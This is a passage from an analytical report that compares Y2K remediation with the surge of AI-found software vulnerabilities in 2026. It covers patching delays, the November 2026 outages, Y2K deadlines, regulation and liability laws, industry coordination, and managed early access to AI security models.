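The maintainers then have to reproduce the flaw, write a patch and check that it does not break the component for other users. This can take a long time if they are a few volunteers who already have hundreds of reports. An AI model may find the next flaw in minutes, and faster discovery makes their queue longer. AI can also write patches, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept each one. The finished patch may wait a little longer if the people involved have agreed on a publication date.

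After the patch is published, each manufacturer that uses the component still has to put the new version into its own product, test the result and release an update before that product is protected. If the component is inside another component, two suppliers have to do this in turn. The flaw is already public, and attackers can study the patch while customers wait for the update.

The customer also has to find out whether it runs an affected product, which is quick only with a good inventory. Its staff should then install the update on a test copy and check whether the systems that depend on the product still work. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that an AI tool may find a flaw within seconds without identifying what else the fix will break. The person who approves the change may see only the tool's recommendation, not the other systems the change will affect.

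Testing is only one reason customers delay installing updates. Many updates require a restart, so a hospital or a bank has to choose a time when it can do without the system. The maker of a medical device or a factory machine may refuse to support equipment with an update the maker hasn't approved. Older equipment may have no update available. Small firms often have nobody responsible for installing updates.

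Managers can also have a personal reason to delay a patch, even when installing it at once would make the organisation safer. Attackers never use most vulnerabilities, so a manager who delays a patch by a month will usually suffer no visible harm. But if the manager installs it at once and it stops customers from making payments, everyone will know who made the decision.

Even after a patch is approved, a careful organisation updates a few machines first and watches them before it updates the rest. Some machines will be switched off or unreachable, and others will download the patch but keep running the old version until someone restarts them. An organisation that counts a patch as installed as soon as it is sent out may therefore overestimate how many of its machines are safe.

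Y2K teams also had to test repairs and find a time to install them. But they could plan backwards from 1 January 2000, and an unfinished repair usually did no harm until the system reached a date it could not handle. The risk from a vulnerability often rises on the day the patch comes out, so each day of testing is another day the system is open to attack.

### The outages of November 2026

Several large US organisations suffered outages between 12 and 17 November 2026, and many people suspected that hurried patching had caused them. The evidence for this varies widely between cases. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the causes that the organisations gave. The US government said there was no indication that the outages were linked or caused by attackers.

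| Outage | Cause the organisation gave | Who attributed it to security patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | Defect in a July update to network servers | Nobody specifically |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | New router overwhelmed the network | Nobody specifically |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Software bug | A senator's office and, reportedly, bank executives |
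| Apple, 17 November | Internal update | Nobody specifically |
| Marriott, 17 November | Technical issue | Nobody specifically |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Routine maintenance | The director of national intelligence |

The evidence that patching caused a disruption is strongest for the NSA, the US agency that intercepts communications and protects government networks. Its internal network for classified messages was disrupted for three days. NSA (2026) announced only a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and said that its mission-critical capabilities were still working. But Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television that some systems had not restarted as expected after staff patched flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

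*NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) cites a person familiar with the situation who confirmed Clayton's account. The NSA's wording fits this account, since installing patches is a form of maintenance. AI's role is less clear. Grantham-Philips and colleagues write that AI helped find the PHP flaws, but Matishak wrote on the second day of the outage that nobody yet knew whether AI or a person had found the flaw involved in it.

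JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo all had outages that week, but the evidence linking these outages to botched patches is second-hand. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the banks' outages as well as the NSA's. The *Washington Sun* reported, citing three people familiar with private talks, that Wall Street executives had told members of Congress the same. Stanciuc notes that her publication had not verified this report. JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug. A patch could have introduced the bug, but the bank did not say so.

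Nikesh Arora, the chief executive of Palo Alto Networks, also attributed "some of the recent outages" to a deluge of patches. He did not say which outages, and his company sells security products.

Microsoft's outage began with a repair, though not necessarily a security patch. Williams reports in *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) that in July the company updated the servers that connect users to Microsoft 365 in order to fix an earlier problem. Microsoft did not say what that problem was, but said the outage had nothing to do with AI. It rolled out the update gradually over several weeks and saw no trouble for more than three months.

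The update contained a defect that appeared only under certain kinds of heavy load, when many processes on a server delayed each other by competing for the same resource. Microsoft had load-tested the update, but on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem was less severe. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) names three conditions that exposed the defect on 12 November. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the messaging service Teams had moved to the affected servers, and North American use was at its peak. The servers should have been able to handle all three conditions at once.

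As each server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the others and overloaded them too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Microsoft could not quickly undo the change with its normal method because the defect was several months old, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July update defect* (2026). Its engineers had to write another update to restore the old behaviour. Testing on the newer machines might have caught the defect, but longer testing would not necessarily have done so.

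A newly installed router at a remote site overwhelmed the FAA's network, according to Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, and the agency stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. It then suspended installation of that make of router. On 17 November it had still not determined the root cause, according to ABC News' *FAA halts router installation following nationwide ground stop* (2026). Apple blamed an internal update without saying whether the update was related to security, and Marriott gave even less detail.

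The NSA's outage is therefore the only one that a named official has traced to particular security patches. Several of the others followed a change to a working system, which is a common cause of outages even without a surge of patches. Slashdot's *US Intelligence Chief Predicts More Tech Outages As Systems Undergo Upgrades* (2026) reports that Clayton said on 22 November that Americans should expect further outages as companies and agencies modernise old systems, but that the upgrades are necessary for performance and security.

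## What made organisations act before the deadline?

Repairing date faults took money and staff that managers wanted for other projects, and some repairs broke systems that had been working. A manager who put the work off might have changed jobs before anything failed. From 1996, politicians, regulators and large customers gave managers reasons to act sooner, such as budget threats, public grades, fines and lost sales. Organisations often faced several of these pressures at once, so it is hard to tell how much effect each one had.

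### The president's order

On 4 February 1998 President Clinton signed Executive Order 13073 (White House, *Year 2000 Conversion*, 1998). It set a federal policy that Y2K should not disrupt any critical programme, and required agency heads to give the work their highest priority. Each department also had to send the new President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion an official with authority to commit the department's resources. The order set no penalty for falling behind and gave nobody a right to enforce it in court, so it depended on the president's authority over his appointees.

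The compliance figures show no immediate effect from Clinton's order. OMB reported that the share of mission-critical federal systems ready for 2000 rose from 19% in August 1997 to 27% in November. It was about 35% when Clinton signed the order and 50% by August 1998 (OMB, *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion*, 1998). The share therefore rose by roughly eight percentage points a quarter both before and after the order. But OMB counted a system as ready only once it had been tested and was in use, so any work the order prompted may not have shown up until later.

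### OMB's deadlines and budget threats

OMB could put more direct pressure on agencies because it helped decide their budgets. From May 1997 it made the 24 main agencies report their progress every quarter, and from August it sorted them into three tiers. The first agencies in the bottom tier were the Departments of Agriculture, Education and Transportation and the Agency for International Development. OMB warned these four that they risked severe limits on technology spending for two years.

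Officials doubted that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would carry out its threat to suspend IT funds. One said the warning was "just that", according to Route Fifty's *OMB cracks 2000 whip, might suspend IT funds* (1997), and another said no budget would change before October 1998. But the threat was useful to people inside the agencies who wanted the work done. Anne Thomson Reed, Agriculture's chief information officer, sent the heads of its bureaus a memo that blamed their performance for putting the department's technology projects at risk. Agriculture also stopped any technology purchase above $25,000 unless it was an emergency or directly related to Y2K.

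Government Executive's *White House Y2K Crackdown* (1997) reported that by November OMB was forcing a dozen or more departments that had fallen behind to move money from other technology projects to Y2K repairs. OMB also made new technology money for 1999 depend on Y2K progress. Some agencies set similar conditions internally. At the Department of Energy, officials had to certify that their programmes were making adequate progress before they received technology funds.

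OMB brought its deadlines forward too. Agencies now had to finish renovation by September 1998 instead of December, and have repaired systems in service by March 1999 instead of November. This left nine months to fix anything that went wrong. Many agencies responded by planning to finish a large number of systems in the last month before the deadline. OMB found this troubling because technology projects often run late, and from June 1998 it made agencies in the lower two tiers report every month.

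Of the four agencies that OMB first warned, only Agriculture had left the bottom tier a year later. Defense, Energy, State, and Health and Human Services had joined the other three. The prospect of extra money may have contributed to the slow progress. Renato DiPentima, a former deputy commissioner of the Social Security Administration, thought many agencies were gambling that the longer they waited, the more likely they were to get it. Congress did provide $3.35 billion in emergency Y2K funds in October 1998, although agencies that had started on time could also need money to fix faults found in testing.

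OMB's pressure was also weaker outside the government. Private contractors processed Medicare claims on 74 mission-critical systems of their own. The Department of Health and Human Services had little legal power over these contractors, so it had to prepare a proposal for new legislation.

Agencies moved much faster in the months before the March 1999 deadline, when the official share of mission-critical systems ready for 2000 rose to 92%, but according to Willemssen only 13 of the 24 agencies finished on time. The 92% is also hard to interpret, because OMB let agencies decide which systems were mission-critical, and their lists shrank from 8,589 systems in November 1997 to 6,123 by March 1999. Agencies had planned to retire 381, which explains only a small part of the drop. Some of the other removals may have been sensible, such as merging duplicate systems. But if the total had stayed at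 8,589, the same number of finished systems would have been about 66% of it.

### Horn's report cards

From 1996, Stephen Horn's House subcommittee, which oversaw federal management, gave each agency a letter grade for its Y2K work. Newspapers could report a letter grade more easily than a table showing the percentage of systems repaired. Horn could not cut an agency's budget on his own, so the penalty for a bad grade was mainly embarrassment.

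According to Nextgov's *Rep. Horn gives agencies 'F' for Y2K work* (1998), the subcommittee graded agencies mainly on the share of mission-critical systems they had repaired and the share they expected to have ready by March 1999. It also considered contingency plans, embedded chips and data exchanges. The government's overall grade fell from D− in February 1998 to F in May because agencies were finishing more systems but not fast enough. Horn called their performance "dismal" and urged Clinton to address the nation.

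The grades were only as accurate as the agencies' own reports; "This is not our data," Horn said. The subcommittee's staff also admitted that the grading was subjective. In 1997 they gave NASA a failing grade because it hadn't finished its assessment, although it had done 96% of the work and some other departments had done less than half. In May 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency's grade fell from a B to an F, but OMB placed the agency in the top tier both before and after.

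The best evidence that the grades had an effect comes from the Department of Energy, which got an F in May 1998 and later told GAO that measures like the report cards had attracted senior managers' attention and motivated staff. Poor grades did not lead every agency to improve. *Horn issues final Y2K report cards, chastises agencies that still aren't ready* (Dat, 1999) reports that the government finished with a B+ and fifteen agencies earned an A, but the Justice Department fell from C− in August 1999 to D in the final round.

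OMB and Horn both relied on agencies' own reports, so those reports needed checking. Agencies hired independent reviewers, and their inspectors general examined the reports. OMB noted that these checks had found systems that agencies wrongly believed were compliant.

Britain's central government also collected progress reports from its departments. Kevin Quigley, who compared the British and American programmes in *Responding to Crises in the Modern Infrastructure* (2008), criticised the British reports for covering everything from the critical to the mundane. Departments that must report on every system spend staff time on minor ones, and a minister reading the reports may not notice that an important system is late. The American reports concentrated on mission-critical systems, which kept them shorter but gave agencies a reason to leave difficult systems off the list.

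### Bank examiners

Banks faced the closest supervision. Federal regulators already examined banks on site for soundness, and in 1997 they added Y2K to those examinations. The FDIC's *Year 2000 Readiness Assessments* (1998) describes three ratings: satisfactory, needs improvement and unsatisfactory. The regulators set dates for each stage of the work and expected banks to finish testing and put their critical systems into service by 30 June 1999.

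US bank regulators at first gave advice, but in October 1998 they issued joint guidelines in which "the 'should's' have become 'shall's,'" according to a legal commentary on Mondaq (1999). A bank that fell short might have to submit a plan. If it failed to submit the plan or carry it out on time, it could face a cease-and-desist order and civil penalties. The regulators could still decide when to act, according to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1998), which supervises national banks. On 14 December 1998, the Federal Reserve issued a cease-and-desist order against a bank in Tucumcari, New Mexico, according to Mondaq's *Year 2000 bank examinations the regulators have arrived*.

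John Hawke, who ran the OCC, described the results to Congress in April 1999 (Hawke, *Testimony of John D. Hawke, Jr*). His examiners had completed or were completing at least three visits to every national bank, and they also inspected companies that processed data for banks. The OCC had issued 353 supervisory directives, which are instructions to correct particular problems, and only 18 were still outstanding. It had used stronger measures in a few dozen cases. About 75% of national banks had finished testing their internal critical systems by the end of 1998, and 95% had done so three months later.

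Hawke credited the enforcement, but he was judging his own agency's work, and some late banks would have finished in those three months anyway. The OCC's evidence is still better than a report card based on self-reporting, because examiners visited the banks, identified which ones were behind, and returned to check whether they had caught up.

A bank could be rated satisfactory before it had finished testing. At the end of 1998, examiners gave that rating to 97% of national banks, although about a quarter had not fully tested their internal systems by the target date. Hawke explained that the target was only "substantial" completion, which the regulators had not yet defined, and that examiners also considered other factors. He promised to be stricter about the June deadline. With few exceptions, a bank that missed it would lose its satisfactory rating.

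### Brokers and listed companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, relied more on disclosure. It required brokerage firms to file a form by 31 August 1998 describing their repairs and contingency plans. In October it charged 37 firms with failing to file all or part of the form (SEC, 1998). Nineteen settled, paying between $5,000 and $25,000 each and $235,000 in total. The brokerage industry's own regulator took action against another 59 firms for filing late.

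These firms, most of them tiny, were fined for missing paperwork, regardless of the state of their computers. In InvestmentNews' *Fed Computer Rules May Punch Little Guys*, one owner whose firm was fined $5,000 said he had asked the SEC for help with the questions and got none. The fine was about a quarter of his annual income. A $25,000 fine would hardly have mattered to a large brokerage, but a public charge might have worried its customers.

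In 1999 the SEC proposed to close any brokerage that was not ready for Y2K by mid-October, and the final rule gave late firms until 15 November. By the end of August, 23 brokerages and one transfer agent (a firm that keeps records of who owns shares) had admitted they were not ready. By the deadline, all 24 had certified that they were, according to the SEC's *Disclosure Documents Indicate All Broker Dealers and Non-Bank Transfer Agents Ready* (1999). The threat of closure gives a firm a strong reason to finish the work, but also to say it has finished even if it hasn't. The SEC was still checking the certificates in mid-November.

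A joint test gave better evidence that the industry was ready. In March and April 1999, about 400 firms traded with one another on systems set to dates around the new year. The SEC (1999) reported that more than 250,000 results contained only four Y2K errors, which the firms quickly fixed.

The SEC had less control over the thousands of other companies that sold shares to the public. In July 1998 it published guidance on what they had to tell investors about Y2K, and its chairman, Arthur Levitt, wrote to the executives of more than 9,000 of them. A company that misled investors about its readiness could be liable for fraud, so an executive who had to sign a statement about repairs had a reason to ask the technical staff how the repairs were going. By December the companies were disclosing significantly more, but the SEC's staff still doubted the quality of the disclosures. Longer statements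 do not prove that the companies repaired more systems, because lawyers could write cautious ones without changing the repair plan.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded that there was too little time for top-down regulation except in industries already heavily regulated. It cited finance as an industry where regulation could work and small chemical producers as one where it could not. Before Y2K became urgent, bank regulators already had trained examiners, a list of every bank and the legal power to punish. A new regulator for chemical plants would have had about two years to acquire all three. The committee added that most information about compliance was out of date as soon as it was published, so rules based on written reports would have lagged behind the work.

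### Customers and suppliers

Outside the regulated industries, much of the pressure came from customers. Large companies sent questionnaires to their suppliers, asked them to certify that their products and systems would work in 2000, and could switch to other suppliers if they couldn't. The federal government used its buying power in the same way. By early 1997 it had a single definition of Y2K compliance for its purchases, and an interim rule generally required agencies to buy only products that met the definition or could be made to meet it. AT&T and Sprint, which carried the government's long-distance calls, formally committed to being ready.

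Industries also began to check on one another. Telephone companies checked on power companies, banks on telephone companies, and power companies on both. The committee thought that publishing the results gave organisations a reason not to finish last. It also suggested, as one possible explanation for the low number of failures abroad, that multinational companies had strongly influenced how well their host countries prepared.

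A supplier's certificate was weaker evidence than a test, because the supplier might sign it without checking or might rely on a promise from its own supplier. Many suppliers refused to sign anything. Even the federal government struggled to get answers from the makers of telephone equipment, medical devices and building systems, mostly because they feared lawsuits, the same fear that kept companies from sharing test results. Small customers had even less influence over large software companies.

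Companies were also willing to do this work because much of the benefit went to them. *A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) contrasts the effort on Y2K with businesses' resistance to taking precautions on environmental problems, where firms often demanded more proof before spending. The evidence about Y2K was uncertain too, but a company that repaired its payroll system protected its own payroll, whereas a factory that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone. Y2K repairs also had an end date and did not require a company to sell less of what it made.

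Security patches fall between these cases. A company that installs one protects itself, the people whose data it holds, and others whom an attacker might reach through its systems. It has no reason to count the benefits to others when it decides how much to spend, unless a law or a customer makes it do so.

### The two liability laws

Congress passed two laws that changed companies' risk of being sued. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 19 October 1998 addressed suppliers' reluctance to talk by limiting companies' liability for statements they made about Y2K in good faith. It also eased the fear that competitors who shared information would break antitrust law. The act did not force any company to publish, but one that had tested a pump controller, for example, could publish the result with less risk of a lawsuit if the result turned out to be wrong.

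The President's Council believed that the law had enabled more disclosure. Willemssen gives two examples: large telephone companies offered to share information with smaller ones, and electricity industry leaders held regional conferences for local distributors about faulty chips and how to test for them. The head of a technology trade association said that the law had let firms solve problems together more quickly. All of these witnesses had supported the effort, and sharing would have increased anyway as the deadline approached. But the law addressed the fear that suppliers had given as their reason for silence, so it plausibly increased sharing.

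The law also came late. In August 1998, a month before agencies' renovation deadline, OMB was still complaining about vendors who would not answer. A company that learned in 1999 that a product was faulty had little time left to replace it.

The Y2K Act, Public Law 106-37, became law on 20 July 1999. (The Senate committee's final report wrongly numbers it 106-31.) It was meant to discourage frivolous lawsuits and get the parties to fix problems instead. A customer generally had to give the supplier 30 days' notice before suing for damages. If the supplier agreed to attempt a repair, the customer had to wait another 60 days, according to FindLaw's *Clinton-Congress Compromise Y2K Legislation to Muffle Litigation Fireworks Temporarily*. The Act also restricted class actions and let defendants move some of them to federal court. It did not apply to claims for personal injury.

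The Y2K Act also limited what a customer could win. FindLaw's *New Federal Y2K Act Reins in Year 2000 Lawsuits* explains that a customer who sued for negligence usually could not recover lost profits or the cost of interrupted business unless the contract allowed such claims, the harm was intentional, or the failure directly damaged other property. Suppose a shop lost $100,000 in sales because its tills failed. Unless its contract covered lost sales, the shop usually could not recover that money by suing for negligence.

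The Act's notice period gave suppliers a chance to repair a product before paying lawyers, but its limits on damages made it cheaper to leave the product faulty. Both effects were probably small, because the Act came less than six months before 2000, by which time most suppliers had already decided what to repair.

GAO searched for lawsuits that invoked the Y2K Act (*Federal and State Court Cases That Invoked the Y2K Act*, 2000). It found 95 cases about Y2K, of which 53 were too early for the Act to apply. Parties invoked the Act in 18 of the other 42. In 15 of those 18, the defendant invoked it first, and was usually a hardware or software maker whose customer wanted it to pay for an upgrade. The parties used the Act mainly to dispute whether a state or federal court should hear the case (10 cases) and to challenge class actions (10 cases). They used its provisions for settling disputes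 out of court in only six cases.

There were far fewer lawsuits than forecast. When Congress was considering the Act, some legal experts estimated that Y2K litigation could cost $1 trillion, according to IT World Canada. The Act may have helped prevent lawsuits, but nobody collected figures on how many disputes ended after a notice, so its effect is unclear. Most courts did not track Y2K cases, so GAO may also have missed some lawsuits.

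The dates of the cases suggest a simpler reason, which is that there were few serious failures to sue about. GAO found 51 cases from 1998, 41 from 1999 and only one from 2000, filed in March, although it kept searching until August. The waiting period was at most 90 days, so it could not have held back every claim about a January failure until after the search ended.

### Duties to patch in 2026

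The closest present-day match to OMB's deadlines is a November 2021 directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It requires federal civilian agencies to fix every flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities by a set date, normally within two weeks for recent flaws. Like Clinton's order, the directive carries no fines. But it applies only after attackers have started using a flaw, whereas the Y2K deadlines required agencies to act before anything failed. An agency can therefore meet every date on the list and still have thousands of unpatched flaws that an AI model could turn into exploits.

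Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted, has required makers of products containing software to report any actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours. The main duties start on 11 December 2027, when makers will have to handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Makers that fail to do so can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. For products sold before the December 2027 date, makers must report exploited flaws, but the Act does not generally require them to supply a patch.

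Finance and a few other regulated industries still have the most detailed rules, much as the Senate committee would have expected. DORA, an EU law, has required financial firms to manage their technology risks and report major incidents since January 2025. US bank regulators adopted a rule in 2021 that gives banks 36 hours to report a serious computer incident. Reliability standards for the US power grid give operators of important control systems 35 days to evaluate a new security patch, and another 35 to install it or make a plan to reduce the risk.

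In 1998, the SEC wanted companies to tell investors how far their Y2K repairs had got. Its cybersecurity disclosure rules now concentrate on attacks that have happened. Under a rule it adopted in 2023, a listed company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must also describe each year how it manages cyber risk, but it does not have to say how many known flaws it has left unpatched.

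Software liability differs between the EU and the US. A new EU directive treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a missing security update. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property or lost personal data, so a company cannot use it to recover lost sales. In the US, a business customer usually has to rely on its contract, and software licences commonly exclude most damages, so it is in much the same position as the shop with the broken tills.

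Many of the people who would have to do the work have no legal duty to do it. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover volunteers who publish free code outside any business, even when thousands of commercial products contain their work. A manufacturer that has closed cannot issue updates. Households can keep using an old router indefinitely. A small private firm outside the regulated industries usually has no deadline for installing a patch, although its customers may set one by contract, and it may face penalties under data-protection law after a breach. The trailing-edge organisations that worry Murphy and Stone are often firms of this kind.

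## How did industries and governments coordinate?

No regulator set Y2K deadlines for most American companies, but the federal government could still bring them together. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion from early 1998, spent much of the next two years persuading trade associations, state governments and other countries to organise their own repairs and share their progress with one another.

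### The President's Council

In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, Koskinen described how he set up the Council. He visited every cabinet secretary and agency head and let each one choose any representative who knew the agency's work broadly and could make decisions on the spot. He also invited independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve, which usually keep their distance from White House projects, and they all agreed to join.

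At an early retreat, the members spent an afternoon listing the areas outside the federal government where computer failures would seriously hurt the country. They started with electricity, telecommunications, finance and transport, and ended with 25, including water treatment, drug makers, chemical companies and local government. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem counted more than 20 working groups that grew out of this list. Each group brought a federal agency together with the industry's national bodies.

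| Industry | Industry body | Federal partner |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | North American Electric Reliability Council | Department of Energy |
| Telecommunications | Network Reliability and Interoperability Council | National Communications System |
| Airlines | Air Transport Association | Department of Transportation |
| Securities | Securities Industry Association | Securities and Exchange Commission |
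| Oil | American Petroleum Institute | Department of Energy |

Many trade associations were reluctant to coordinate, telling Koskinen that they lobbied and wrote policy papers but "never organize operations". He had to convince them that federal officials had come to help, not to give orders. Their members' lawyers were also warning against sharing information, but Congress eased that fear with the 1998 disclosure law.

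The associations were worth persuading because they already knew their members. The Department of Energy would have struggled to contact thousands of local electricity distributors individually, whereas an association could survey them and pass on test results. But a small firm outside any association could easily miss both the survey and the results.

Koskinen had no authority over state governors either, so he relied on embarrassment. He arranged a meeting with the National Governors Association and invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator, expecting that any state without one would quickly appoint one. He advised governors and company presidents who knew nothing about computers to ask "how are we doing on Y2K?" at every senior staff meeting. Some leaders then wanted him at the meetings, and he attended monthly sessions with the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Transportation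 and the mayor of Washington.

### What the industries told one another

The telephone, power and banking industries assessed one another because each depended on at least one of the others. Telephone exchanges need electricity, power companies need telephone lines to run their networks efficiently, and banks need both to move money. A power company that had repaired all its own systems could still struggle to run its network efficiently if the local telephone exchange failed.

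Companies have an obvious reason to sound reassuring about their own progress, but a bank that depends on the telephone company has a reason to examine that company's progress more closely. The Senate committee thought that once these industries began publishing reports on each other's readiness, they realized that looking only at their own systems was self-defeating.

Industries and governments shared much of their Y2K information openly on the internet. Nearly every business with a website posted a statement about Y2K, and trade associations explained how their members could prepare. The Food and Drug Administration published a list of medical devices with links to the manufacturers' information, so a hospital could look up a device before testing it.

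Some organisations still kept detailed databases to themselves. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that private test results for particular devices helped the people who had them. But private information about whole organisations, such as airports' readiness plans, was usually no better than public information, and sometimes less accurate.

From January 1999, the working groups also published quarterly progress reports. The oil and gas industry worried that people would panic if it admitted to being only 40% done. Koskinen argued that the public would believe such a figure, because an industry that wanted to lie would say it had finished. He thought people would then trust the industry when it did report finishing. He also encouraged towns to hold "community conversations", where the local bank, telephone company and utilities answered questions in public, and he attended 23 of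 them.

### The Information Coordination Center

For the rollover, the Council ran an Information Coordination Center with a staff of about 175 to 200, made up of administrators, federal agency officials, and contractors who looked after the data system. The working groups that had tracked repairs through 1998 and 1999 now reported what was happening.

The Center assumed that every sector was working normally, or "green", and asked contributors to report only incidents that might change this. A problem with a significant effect would turn the sector yellow, for caution, or red, for serious disruption. This saved the staff from reading thousands of reports that nothing had happened, but a sector could also stay green because nobody had sent in a report.

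The Center had started late, and its reporting system had problems during an exercise in December 1999. Many of its contributors had never had to report incidents as they happened. The Senate committee still judged it a success and praised its coordination of officials from many public and private bodies. But there was no major crisis over the New Year weekend, so nobody found out how well the Center would have handled one.

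The Center had high-ranking officials from many agencies in one building, where they could have conferred quickly in an emergency, although it was not meant to make decisions. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) put about 800 of its employees on duty. For the first time, emergency managers in all 50 states and the US territories were at work at the same time and in direct contact with FEMA, waiting for a single hazard.

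Companies had their own fallback plans. Many brought in extra staff to watch important systems at midnight and test them straight afterwards, and some trade associations opened command centres. Infrastructure operators often switched to manual operation or kept people on standby to take over. The Senate committee thought this let operators correct faults quickly and may have prevented further failures. Fallback planning also helped countries that had started too late to do anything else, and it worked better there than the committee had expected.

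This kind of fallback plan works whatever the cause of the failure. A water company that can run its pumps by hand can do so after a date fault, a botched patch or an attack, although an attacker might interfere with the fallback too. The International Y2K Cooperation Center stressed that organisations had to test their contingency plans as well as write them.

### Two meetings at the United Nations

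Koskinen visited the UN in spring 1998, but by the summer he could see that it would not take on the problem by itself. With the help of Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's UN ambassador, he invited member countries to a meeting in December. He hoped about 30 would come. He later recalled that 100 did, while the Senate committee and the Cooperation Center both put the number at about 120. Koskinen told Congress that "probably half" of them had not been sure why they were there.

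Twelve Y2K leaders from different countries organised the first meeting, so that it would not look like an American project, and then arranged further meetings on each continent. The delegates asked to meet again, and in June 1999 more than 170 countries sent representatives to New York. By then, nearly all of them had a serious national programme. The first meeting probably helped, though the deadline was also six months closer.

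The delegates had also wanted a permanent office to connect their efforts until the rollover. The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in February 1999 under UN auspices, with money from the World Bank. It had the backing of both when it approached governments, but it was never formally part of either, so it did not have to wait for their procedures. The Center sent a bulletin to more than 400 correspondents about every ten days, organised 45 conferences, and helped late starters find tools and test results that others had already produced. It did not repair systems itself. It also belonged to a network of donor countries and international bodies that was ready to help any country that could not manage serious failures alone.

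The Center came to trust people close to a problem more than outside forecasters. For example, Finland's gas company, which depended completely on Russian gas, publicly and correctly dismissed some analysts' fears that Russian supplies would fail. National coordinators would be held responsible for what happened, so the Center thought they had more to lose from false optimism than from caution.

This argument is stronger for forecasts than for reports of failures, because even a coordinator whose forecast was accurate had little reason to publicize small failures. The Center's website collected reports from 159 countries before and after the rollover. According to the Senate committee, 32 countries, including Britain, Canada and Germany, reported no incidents on the site, although reliable news services had found many in those countries.

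### What survived

The main Y2K bodies soon closed. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, the Cooperation Center was due to close the next day, and the President's Council shut down that spring. Many organisations kept the inventories and emergency plans they had made, and people kept their contacts in other industries. FEMA and the states considered reusing the Coordination Center's system for reporting infrastructure failures.

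The Senate committee wanted the partnerships to continue because it expected protecting critical infrastructure from attack to be the next big challenge. It also thought an international body like the Cooperation Center would be useful for future problems. But nobody kept the Y2K bodies going as a standing organisation to handle the next emergency. The US government still pairs critical industries with lead agencies, but that arrangement goes back to a separate 1998 presidential directive on infrastructure protection.

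### Who gets early access in 2026

In 2026, AI companies run some of the most important programmes for coordinating repairs. They use managed access, giving selected defenders a capable model before its general release. Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing. Many of them produce software that others depend on, so a single fix may protect millions of machines. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that the first group consisted largely of big US firms.

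OpenAI prefers to admit more defenders and give them different levels of access, with safeguards that depend on the level. The first cohort of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme included the security firms Semgrep, Calif, Trail of Bits and Socket, according to Socket's blog (Gooding, 2026). A related programme, described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), helps maintainers of free software. It combines the company's most capable security models with human experts, who review the findings and help write patches. This is meant to spare maintainers from sorting through even more reports. The first projects included the Python and Go programming languages and cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Push With New Patch the Planet Initiative*.

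Both companies decide for themselves whom to admit. Koskinen's Council chose which industries to organise, but once a working group published its advice, any company could use it. Publishing the advice carried little risk because a list of pumps with date faults was of almost no use to an attacker. A model that finds vulnerabilities can help anyone who has access to it, including an attacker, so its developer has a reason to restrict access.

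Ee and Kraprayoon argue for managed access because finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. If attackers and defenders receive a model on the same day, an attacker needs only one flaw that still works, while defenders have to write, test and install a patch for each one. Early access lets defenders do some of this work first. It creates an adaptation buffer, the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability, although nobody knows in advance how long the buffer will last.

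The paper acknowledges that managed access has several drawbacks. It delays the benefits of a new model for everyone else, divides organisations into those that have the model and those that do not, and makes the developer's claims harder to check. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release may be right, but it also gains publicity from the claim, and most outsiders cannot test the model themselves.

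### The case for widening access

Ee and Kraprayoon think current programmes leave out many of the organisations that need help most, such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities. Many are what Murphy and Stone call trailing-edge organisations, and cannot match the salaries banks pay security staff. They have been protected partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. If AI makes attacks cheap, that protection may disappear quickly.

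Access to Mythos would do little for a hospital that has nobody to supervise the model, so Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to fund practical tools as well as access. They would start with energy, water, transport and communications, and with the cloud and security companies that already serve many customers. National laboratories could provide simulated control systems where developers could safely test new tools. Engineers would then work inside the organisations to install the tools.

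ARPA-H, a US health research agency, already has a programme investing more than $40 million in tools that find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, and one of its teams is building simulated hospitals for testing. Ee and Kraprayoon think other sectors could copy this programme. They doubt that the market will produce such tools unaided, because security companies have little reason to build products for small customers whose systems vary widely.

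Experience with Y2K supports part of this argument. Late starters benefited from tools and test results they could use immediately, and would have gained much less from permission to do the research themselves. The main difficulty is time. By the paper's own account, training skilled staff could take years, while the head start from managed access may last only months. Working through cloud and security companies is probably the fastest option, since one company can protect thousands of customers without each having to hire an expert. However, this doesn't protect equipment those companies don't manage.

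Ee and Kraprayoon proposed a group of early-access defenders much like Project Glasswing in 2025, so they are not neutral. Their description of who is left out may also be out of date. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a programme called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, announced on 3 September 2026, three months after their article.

### The private plan to repair PHP

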